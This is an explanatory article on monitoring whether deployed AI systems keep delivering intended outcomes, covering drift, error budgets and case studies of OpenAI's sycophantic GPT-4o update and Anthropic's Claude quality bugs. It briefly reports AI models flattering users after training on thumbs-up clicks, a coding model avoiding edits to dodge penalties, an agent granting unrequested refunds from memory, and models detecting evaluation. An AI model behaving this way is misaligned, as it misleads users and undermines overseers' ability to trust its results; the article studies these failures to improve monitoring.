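# Monitoring whether adaptive AI systems keep delivering intended outcomes over time

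## What does it mean for an AI system to keep delivering its intended outcome?

Outcome monitoring means checking whether a deployed AI system still gives people the results they adopted it for. Software engineers have long monitored whether a service responds, and hospital statisticians have long checked whether a risk score still matches what happens to patients. AI systems need both kinds of checks, because a system can keep responding normally while its results get worse.

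A hypothetical company runs a customer-support chatbot, built on a large language model, that answers every request within two seconds. In January, 80% of customers who brought it a problem had no further trouble with that problem over the next 14 days. By June, the figure is 70%. The servers are up, the error log is empty, and the company has met its internal speed target (a service level objective) every day.

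The assistant's *output* is what it produces, such as an answer or a refund. The *outcome* is what happens in the world afterwards, in this case whether the problem stays solved for 14 days. The true result for one conversation, solved or not, is its *label*. Because labels take two weeks to arrive, the company also watches a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain, such as the thumbs-up customers can click at the end of a chat. The 70% figure means little without a *baseline*, the period, dataset or alternative against which the company compares current results. The baseline could be January's results or those of the human staff who used to handle the same requests, and the two comparisons could easily lead to opposite conclusions.

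In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. They describe "silent failures", in which the software raises no error and returns technically valid responses, but those responses have become less accurate, relevant or safe.

A second invented example is a hospital model that predicts readmission within 30 days, where the intended outcome is harder to pin down. The model gives each patient a risk score at discharge, and the label is whether the patient came back within 30 days. The hospital wants patients to stay well, and a score helps only if a nurse calls the right patients and the call does some good. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a real model of this kind, and in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* they caution that ranking patients by risk does not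 identify which of them will benefit from a given intervention. The scores can stop matching readmissions, but the follow-up calls can also stop helping while the scores remain accurate, and a hospital that tracks only the scores will miss this second failure.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

A system is adaptive in the mildest sense if its outputs vary with its inputs while the model stays fixed. The readmission model gives a frail 80-year-old and a healthy 30-year-old different scores with the same formula. Medical regulators call such a model "locked". *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the standard definition, in which the same input always gives the same result and use does not change the model. (Many chatbots don't meet the first condition even when nobody changes them, because they choose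 their words partly at random.) Burgon and colleagues warn that a locked model can still become less accurate when the clinic around it changes. This kind of system is the easiest to monitor because the model is fixed, so a change in results must come from the cases, the data feed or the way people use the scores.

A system is also adaptive when its supplier or operator changes it, by swapping the model, rewriting the standing instructions (the prompt) or connecting different tools. Burgon and colleagues use "adaptive" only for models that developers retrain in distinct steps. A hospital that retrains its own model knows the date of each step, but a company that rents a language model over the internet may not know when the supplier changes it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes suppliers updating a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its safety policies and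 its serving infrastructure without changing the endpoint, the address that customers' software calls.

Such changes happen often enough to measure. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports on hourly test requests sent to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Six providers had between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. The method detects tiny shifts in the probabilities a model assigns to words, but it does not show their cause or whether answers got worse. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a change with a mundane cause. Its monitoring flagged a shift in one provider's outputs in December 2025, and the provider confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

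For monitoring, the trouble with updates is that the cases often change at the same time. Burgon and colleagues give a toy example in which a performance score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. The test is to run the old version on the new cases. If it also scores 0.8, the update achieved nothing and the new cases were simply easier. If it scores 0.6, the update earned the whole gain. They define two quantities:

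- *learning* = new version on new data − old version on new data
- *potential* = old version on old data − old version on new data

The observed change is learning minus potential. In the "easier cases" explanation, learning is 0 and potential is −0.2, which gives the same +0.2 that a real improvement would. This method suits the readmission model because the hospital can score old patients again with either version. It is harder to apply at the support company, whose supplier may have withdrawn the old model. Even if the old model is still available, replaying an old chat produces a new answer but can't show whether the customer's problem would have stayed solved.

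Finally, a system can learn from use, which is what European law means by adaptiveness. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act refers to systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which an accompanying recital explains as a capacity for self-learning while in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into a training signal and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At one point the training pushed the model towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. The company noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

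An AI system can learn without any change to its model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that keeps a memory of past conversations. In that memory, refunds are associated with good feedback, so the agent starts offering refunds nobody asked for. The researchers also tested this mechanism on 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance by placing past episodes and their feedback in the agent's memory. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose whatever had received good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. Because the researchers wrote those memories by hand, the figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens in live services. But the test does show that an agent's behaviour can go wrong without any model update appearing in the version log.

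If the support assistant learns from thumbs-up clicks, those clicks are no longer independent evidence, since they may rise whether or not problems stay solved. The company then needs a measure that the assistant doesn't learn from. The assistant may also change faster than the company can evaluate it. If a new version came out every five hours, 67 newer versions could be released before the first version's 14-day labels came in.

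### Steady outcomes, changing outputs

An AI system's outputs sometimes have to change for it to keep delivering its intended outcome, so checking that they stay the same is the wrong way to monitor it. If the company shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that still gives the answers it gave in January is misinforming people. Likewise, if the hospital begins admitting sicker patients, the readmission model should produce more high scores.

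It is more worrying when a system's outputs stay stable while its performance declines, as has happened at national scale. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate the chance that a patient will enter hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the algorithm's original formula to more than five million veterans a year. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020. The share of veterans above the high-risk line necessarily stayed at 10%, because the health service converts the scores into percentile ranks. Anyone watching only those two figures would have missed that the share of veterans who actually entered hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and that the share of high-risk flags that proved correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

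### Kinds of drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs (*x*), in the outputs, or in the relation between the inputs and the true results (*y*). Researchers have never fully agreed on the vocabulary. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) credits a 2012 paper with the first attempt to standardise it, and notes that new terms have kept appearing since.

**Input drift** (covariate shift) is a change in P(*x*), the mix of incoming cases. Between 2016 and 2020, 19 of the veterans' algorithm's input variables shifted markedly, including telehealth use, office visits and hospital admissions. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm without those variables, its performance drifted just as much, which suggests that the variables did not cause the lost accuracy.

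**Frequency drift** (label shift, or prior probability shift) is a change in P(*y*), how often the result occurs. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built a real counterpart of the readmission example, a model of 30-day readmission after surgery trained on 2013 data from veterans' hospitals. The readmission rate there fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, and a model tuned to the old rate can overstate the risk after such a fall. When the researchers recalibrated the model each time its accuracy slipped, it needed six recalibrations in ten years, compared with two for a companion model that predicted death.

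The share of an algorithm's flags that are correct can fall substantially just because the outcome it predicts becomes rarer. If the veterans' algorithm had kept its 2016 rates of catching true cases and wrongly flagging others, the fall in hospital stays and deaths would still have cut its share of correct flags from 18% to about 15%, which is most of the decline Kolla and colleagues observed.

**Relation drift** (concept drift) is a change in P(*y* given *x*), meaning the same inputs now lead to different results. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* covers a call centre that adjusted its staffing and consolidated its staff's skills. Models trained on data from before those changes later ranked calls worse than guessing would, scoring 0.32 to 0.38 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding operational data to the inputs raised one model's score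 to 0.715, so some of the apparent change in the relation was probably due to information missing from the original inputs.

These kinds of drift rarely occur alone. The overall frequency of a result is the relation averaged over the inputs, so it can change only if the inputs or the relation change. A *harmful shift* is drift that worsens results by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. If the support company had set its tolerance at five percentage points, the fall from 80 to 70 would count as harmful. A surge of questions about a new product would also be drift, but it would not be a harmful shift if the assistant handled them all well.

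### Why testing before release is not enough

A test before release measures one version of a system on one set of cases from one period, and all three can go out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The average prediction was about a third too high at the start of the period and nearly three times the actual rate by the end.

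Repeating the original test does not always help either. The same article describes models for predicting kidney injury in hospital patients that ranked patients by risk about equally well for nine years but increasingly overestimated how likely the injury was. A hospital that rechecked only the ranking would have missed the overestimation.

For chatbots, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives three further reasons: pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions, and some models can detect when someone is evaluating them. The support assistant's outcome also can't be measured before release. Testers can grade its answers, but the outcome depends on whether a real customer goes 14 days without the problem coming back.

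### The official map: NIST AI 800-4

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, is the current official overview of the field in the United States. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, which may be continuous. It covers AI systems and the components they directly interact with, but not questions such as how widely an industry has adopted AI.

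The authors drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and on 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six categories:

| Category | Question | For the support assistant, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do problems stay solved for 14 days? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do answers arrive within two seconds? |
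| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers understand what it did for them? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can someone trick it into issuing refunds? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Do its answers respect consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Does it leave some groups of customers worse off? |

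The most important distinction here is between functionality and operations. Rao and colleagues put the workshop question of how to detect a stale model under functionality, and the questions of how fast a model runs on given hardware and how much downtime it has under operations. At the invented company, the response times and the empty error log help answer the operational questions, but only the 14-day labels reveal the functional decline from 80 to 70. Rao and colleagues concede that their categories overlap. The hardware switch that Leshin and colleagues caught shows why, because it was an operational event that changed the model's output.

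NIST AI 800-4 maps problems and does not prescribe methods. The problems it lists under functionality are basic. Practitioners at the workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and complained that they lacked reliable ground truth to check a system against.

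## How does this differ from monitoring uptime, speed and errors?

Engineers who run ordinary online services rarely have to search for a baseline or ground truth, because they choose the target themselves and the server records whether each request succeeded. Much of their method comes from site reliability engineering, which Google developed for running large services.

### Objectives, budgets and alerts

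Google's *Service Level Objectives* distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A *service level indicator* (SLI) is a measurement of a service, such as availability (the share of requests that succeed) or latency (how long a response takes). A *service level objective* (SLO) is the target for that measurement, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. A *service level agreement* (SLA) is a contract with users that sets consequences, such as a rebate, for missing a target. If an SLA covers only availability, customers have no claim under it when the answers are wrong.

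The *error budget* is 100% minus the objective. An availability objective of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure in 30 days (0.1% of 43,200 minutes). Engineers can also count the budget in requests. In Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service that receives three million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, and an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

Google advises against a target of 100% reliability, partly because changes are the leading cause of outages, so a team that had to prevent every outage could never update its service. A team with some of its error budget left can keep releasing new versions. Once the budget is used up, a policy agreed in advance may require the team to stop releases and work on reliability.

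Engineers set alerts on the *burn rate* so that they can act before the budget runs out. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error rate the objective allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. At 10 it lasts three days, and in a total outage of a 99.9% service the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in one hour (a burn rate of 14.4, which is 2% of the 720 hours in 30 days) or 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6). If the service uses 10% in three days (a burn rate of 1), it suggests only creating a ticket for the next working day.

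### Where the assumptions fail

All this works because the software can count its own failures. A server that cannot handle a request returns a status code in the 500s. In Google's worked example, those codes count as failures and every other response counts as a success. Engineers learn of a failure within seconds, can tie it to one request, and don't have to debate whether it was a failure.

The same definition is easy to apply to an AI service. At a USENIX conference for reliability engineers, Bloomberg (2025) gave an example objective for a language model service, which was that more than 99.9% of calls should return without a 500-series error code. This is a reasonable test of whether the service responds. But when a support assistant invents a refund policy, it still returns code 200, which means success, so the call counts towards the 99.9%.

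Google's method can include checks for correctness. Engineers give a system inputs whose correct outputs they already know and count the matches. This works for the league table of a mobile game, the example in Google's chapter, but less well for a chatbot. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, imagine a test with the question "how many legs do humans have?" and the expected answer "two". A more careful version of the model replies that most people have two but some have one or none, and the test flags a deviation although the answer isn't wrong. The support assistant's labels also arrive after 14 days instead of within seconds.

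Some failures are also normal for an AI system, and the acceptable number depends on the *case mix*, the proportions of easy and hard cases it receives. Suppose the support assistant solves 90% of simple problems and 50% of difficult ones. If three-quarters of the problems are simple, it solves 80% overall. Now suppose the company improves its help pages, so customers solve many simple problems themselves. If half of the remaining problems are difficult, the assistant's overall rate drops to 70%, even though it handles each kind of problem as well as before. Speed also becomes harder to judge because, as Murphy and Underwood point out, a model that summarises hundreds of pages will take longer than one that reads a short form.

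### Five layers where something can go wrong

Teams can monitor an AI system at many points, from whether its server responds to whether a customer's problem stays solved. Naveed and colleagues group these points into five layers.

The *data preparation* layer, or preprocessing, collects and transforms inputs before the model receives them. Checks here can detect missing, stale or malformed data. Weichbrodt (2023), in *Symptom-based alerting for machine learning*, describes a fraud model whose input changed from seconds to milliseconds without causing an error. A simple check on the range of values could catch this fault. But such checks cannot show whether a change matters. A data scientist at a lending company told Weichbrodt that a new monitoring tool produced several alerts a week about shifted input fields, and that the team had acted on none of them.

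The *inference* layer runs from the prepared input to the model's output. Measurements here can show that the readmission model is giving more high scores than last month or, once labels arrive, that its scores no longer match readmissions. If an assistant looks up documents before it answers, engineers need to grade the lookup and the writing separately to tell which caused a bad answer. These measurements don't show what the customer or the nurse did with the output.

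Some systems also have an *agentic* layer, which covers planning, memory and tool use. A log of these steps can reveal problems that aren't apparent from the final message, such as an assistant repeating the same lookup or reaching a correct answer through an unsafe action. But the log can look orderly even when a customer's refund never arrived.

The *serving infrastructure* is the computers, networks and storage that host the system. Monitoring its availability and load reveals outages and overloaded hardware, but doesn't directly measure whether the system's answers are right.

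Finally, people use the outputs at the *application and business* layer, where the company can find out whether problems stay solved. Only this layer shows whether a change made a difference to anyone. It is poor at showing why, because a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of problems that stay solved looks the same whether a help article is out of date, the supplier has swapped the model or the problems have become harder.

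None of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Operational performance, which is quick to measure, is among the properties the sources address most often. Only two sources address monitoring for relation drift, the fewest for any property, although such drift can make a working model wrong.

### Can quality have an error budget?

Some reliability engineers want to apply their method to model quality. In the Google podcast episode *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*, Underwood, who leads reliability at Anthropic, argues that end-to-end model quality is the only objective that people responsible for machine learning reliability can have. Underwood's example is a payment system whose fraud model marks every transaction as fraud. The servers are running and the model is up to date, but the business can't accept any payments, so the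 system "might as well be down".

Changes in model quality also expose subtle faults in data storage, configuration, training and serving, because quality depends on all of them, according to TWIML's *Model Quality as a Reliability Problem*, the abstract of a 2022 talk about experience at Google. For prediction models, *Building Long Term Reliability in Machine learning Models via Service level objectives* (Barman, 2024) suggests an objective for calibration, the match between predictions and what happens. With a tight enough tolerance, such an objective would have shown when the veterans' algorithm began to overestimate risk.

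The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) gives an example in which a quality target of 95% leaves a monthly budget of 5%. A service that uses 0.5% a day will exhaust that budget in 10 days. This is three times the sustainable rate, so an alert set at a burn rate of 3 would go off on the first day, provided someone can grade the answers that day. At the support company, some failures would surface early as customers came back to complain, but the complete result for day one would arrive after 14 days, four days after the budget ran out. The method fits better where true outcomes are known quickly, as in Weichbrodt's example of food delivery, where the company knows the true delivery time after about an hour.

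Suppose the support company aims to resolve 80% of problems and handles 10,000 conversations a month, which gives it a budget of 2,000 failures. Google's first paging alert, at a burn rate of 14.4, would require a failure rate of 14.4 × 20% = 288%, and the second would require 120%. Neither could ever go out, even if the assistant failed every customer. Google gives a similar warning about services with a 90% target. The fall to 70% is a burn rate of 1.5, so only the three-day ticket could respond. But its threshold is exactly 80%, so ordinary chance variation would also keep setting it off if the assistant were performing as well as in January. Engineers can fix this by choosing other thresholds and time windows.

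The assumption that one failure is much like another is harder to fix. Google describes an objective as a level above which almost all users should be happy, but at 80% one customer in five is not. The total also doesn't show who those customers are. If the assistant resolves 85% of 9,000 conversations in English and 35% of 1,000 in Spanish, it resolves 7,650 + 350 = 8,000 of the 10,000. The company has met its 80% objective, but 65% of its Spanish-speaking customers still have their problem. Google's chapter recommends separate objectives for different classes of request or customer, such as premium and free accounts. Separate objectives by language would reveal this gap, although results for small groups vary more by chance.

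Separate groups still don't account for severity. In the hospital, a single error count would give a missed patient the same weight as an unnecessary phone call. Weichbrodt asks the people who depend on a system which outcomes they fear most, and gives each of those outcomes its own alert. In a project on rejecting loan applications, the fear was unfair rejection, so the team set an alert for when precision (the share of rejections that were correct) fell below 95%. When a request to ordinary software fails, the program that sent it can also try again automatically. AI systems often lack this remedy because a customer who receives a confident wrong answer has no reason to ask again.

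Halting releases, the usual response to an exhausted error budget, can do harm. It makes sense when releases cause most of the failures, but if the assistant's results are falling because the company has changed its returns policy, a freeze keeps the outdated answers in place.

A written target and a response agreed in advance are worth keeping, because they require a company to decide what result is unacceptable before it sees the figures. But the company should treat 80% as the minimum below which it must act, and should not treat the remaining 20% as acceptable failures.

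### Why operational metrics are still needed

An outcome measure can miss a total outage. If the assistant is down for a day, customers who can't reach it leave no conversations to label, so the share of problems resolved may not change. An availability alert would catch the outage within minutes.

Operational metrics also help explain a fall in quality. *Observability for LLMs* (Munaf, 2026) gives an example in which the error rate stayed normal and responses slowed only slightly, but quality dropped and complaints rose. Quality dropped because memory on the graphics processors was filling up and requests were queuing, so fewer of the retrieved documents fitted into the model's input and more answers were cut off.

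Many AI system failures have ordinary causes like these. A talk at USENIX (2021) cites a review of 15 years of incident reports on machine learning systems, which attributed 40% of failures to problems inherent in distributed computing and 30% to problems inherent in machine learning. The review appeared in 2020, before today's chatbots, so the proportions may have changed. On Google's podcast, Underwood gives the rule of thumb that the model is the likely cause when a brand-new model is bad, while shared systems are the likely cause when a model that nobody has touched for weeks goes bad at the same moment as five others.

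Sources disagree about who should monitor correctness. Google's chapter on objectives calls it important but says it is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility, because it tends to depend more on the data than on the infrastructure. Underwood argues against this, because a service whose model no longer works as intended is no longer a service. Skills are also an obstacle. Barteneva (2025), in *An SRE Approach to Monitoring ML in Production*, observes that the expertise needed to build machine learning doesn't overlap with the expertise needed to run large distributed systems. In many organisations, nobody does this monitoring. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 report in which half of the practitioners surveyed did not monitor their model's performance in production.

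### The two kinds of monitoring compared

| | Operational monitoring | Outcome monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What is observed | Whether requests succeed, and how fast | What happens afterwards, such as whether a problem stays solved |
| Delay | Seconds to minutes | From about an hour (food delivery) to 14 days (support) or 30 days (readmission) |
| Noise | Low when traffic is heavy | Higher, because some failures are normal and the case mix shifts |
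| Baseline | A fixed target, such as 99.9% | Earlier results or an alternative, such as human staff, on comparable cases |
| Owner | Reliability engineers | Often unclear, between model builders, engineers and the staff who use the outputs |
| Typical response | Restart, add capacity or undo the latest release | Find the cause, then correct the data, the instructions, the model or the way people use it |

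## What happened when deployed AI systems got worse while staying online?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published detailed accounts of three periods when their products kept responding but gave worse answers. Each time, the company's own tests had looked good, and feedback from users helped expose the problem. Outsiders can't check most of the figures in these accounts.

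### OpenAI, April 2025: an update that flattered users

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company doesn't say how many received such answers.

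OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the users' positive reactions than to the testers' impressions.

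Those reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up clicks both to train the model and to test it. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also measures clicks in its A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people tend to click thumbs-up when an answer agrees with them, training on clicks makes the model more agreeable, and the more agreeable model then gets more thumbs-up clicks in the test.

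Along with the clicks, the update introduced changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday, three days after the rollout had finished, it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

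### Anthropic, August to September 2025: three overlapping bugs

Anthropic's first case came from faults in the systems that run its models and involved no new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three of these faults.

On 5 August, a bug began sending some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing (how a service spreads requests across servers) increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, and finished extending it to all its own platforms on 16 September.

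The second bug, a faulty server setting, began on 25 August. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors in code. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice from Anthropic that its Opus 4.1 model was degraded for 56.5 hours. Sonnet 4 had the problem until 2 September.

The third bug began on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). A language model writes by calculating the probability of each possible next word, or part of a word, and then choosing among the likely ones. New code for this step exposed a hidden fault that sometimes excluded the most probable word. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reversed the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug.

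Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and small trial releases. It says these missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades the finished task may still record a success. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic says it relied on them too heavily. Users had begun to complain in early August, but the company couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. When reports spiked on 29 August, it didn't immediately connect them to that day's load balancing change.

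Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't simply open a sample of bad answers and look for a common cause. Users also reported different symptoms on different platforms, because three bugs were causing them.

### Anthropic, March to April 2026: three changes to one product

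The next spring, the faults were in Claude Code and related products. The service that gives other companies' software direct access to the models was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss of quality acceptable. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and the company restored the higher setting on 7 April.

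On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude handled sessions resumed after more than an hour, to reduce computing costs. The change was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most sessions when staff tried to reproduce it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after introducing the change.

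The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, usually, no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. During its investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both models tested. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

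InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading several files before making a change to editing more directly. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden some of the model's reasoning without reducing it. Nolan (2026) reported his reply in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, before Anthropic published its explanation.

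The symptoms Laurenzo reported resemble those Anthropic later explained, but Laurenzo places the start of the shift in late February, before the first change in Anthropic's account, on 4 March. Either Laurenzo's date is too early or something else contributed.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude Code worse to save it. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, also reports that some users felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong.

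### The cases side by side

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, August–September 2025 | Anthropic, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A model update, trained partly on thumbs clicks | (a) Misrouting, (b) corrupted text, (c) faulty word choice | (a) Lower default effort, (b) deleted reasoning, (c) length limit |
| Who was affected | ChatGPT users who received the new GPT-4o | Some users of several Claude models, including about 30% of Claude Code users through misrouting | Users of Claude Code and two related products |
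| Checks that looked fine | Offline evaluations and an A/B test | Benchmarks, spot checks and small trial releases | Code reviews, software tests, staff use and evaluations |
| What exposed it | Early usage and internal signals, including user feedback | User reports, which grew more frequent in late August | User reports, then a broader evaluation for (c) |
| Days from change to fix | About 5, from first release to completed rollback | (a) 30, (b) 8, (c) 9–10 for Haiku 3.5 and 17–18 for Opus 3 | (a) 34, (b) 15, (c) 4 |

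OpenAI's problem was probably easier to recognise because a single update had gone out within two days and the complaints were about the same behaviour. Anthropic's faults reached different groups of users at different times, so some people had problems while others saw nothing wrong.

### Why an average can hide a serious fault

A fault that affects few requests can barely move an overall success rate, however badly it damages those requests. The arithmetic is:

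*fall in overall rate = share of requests with the fault × (success rate without the fault − success rate with it)*

The difference in brackets can't exceed 100 percentage points, so a fault in 0.8% of requests can lower the overall rate by at most 0.8 points.

Such a fault would affect 80 of the support assistant's 10,000 monthly conversations, 64 of which the assistant would normally solve. If all 80 failed, the number solved would fall from 8,000 to 7,936 and the success rate from 80% to 79.36%, a drop that chance alone could produce. Anthropic's misrouted requests got worse answers, but presumably not all of them failed, so the effect on any average would have been even smaller.

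A company with millions of users could in principle detect a fall of half a point, because chance matters less in large samples. But it would need to know the true result for a very large number of requests, and Anthropic's usual checks didn't provide those results.

A fault can also affect a far larger share of users than of requests. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. This calculation doesn't reconstruct Anthropic's figure, because the rate rose over time and the messages weren't independent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. The effect on a user therefore ranged from one odd answer to whole conversations on the wrong server.

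Companies can find such faults by splitting results by server, software version and product, as well as by customer group. Even a fault in 0.8% of all requests would be obvious in a comparison limited to requests sent to the wrong servers. Public status pages rarely help with this. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an October notice, warns that the page's availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ.

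OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was the measure itself. Clicks would have looked good in every group, so separate figures for each group wouldn't have helped.

### User reports as an alarm

Anthropic credits users with helping it diagnose the problems in both of its cases. On 9 September 2025 it thanked them in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it isolate two of the bugs. In 2026 it wrote that people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

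It seems common for generative AI services to get worse while staying online, judging by Microsoft's incident records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors caught the rest. In a closely studied sample of severe generative AI incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output returned without an error, and users often had to report these.

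Human reports were also less likely than monitor alerts to be false alarms in the generative AI services (6.6% compared with 11.0%). The comparison with other services is less clear because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview and their monitoring was immature. Companies may now catch more of these faults automatically.

User feedback can also contain information that another AI system lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) introduced errors into answers and asked a model to improve them. It fixed 86.3% of the errors unaided and 95.6% with simulated user feedback. Feedback from real conversations raised the rate from 70% to 89%. For the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the researchers asked an AI judge (a language model that grades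 outputs) which revision was better. It picked the corrected one 34% of the time. The figures for real conversations are rough, because human reviewers often disagreed with the automated check on whether a problem was fixed. Still, they are a reason not to dismiss a complaint just because an AI judge detects no problem.

But complaints are a poor guide to the size or cause of a problem. Willison remarks that complaints about models getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort feedback from real conversations and kept only 47.9% of it as relevant to everyone asking the same question. The rest included personal preferences, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

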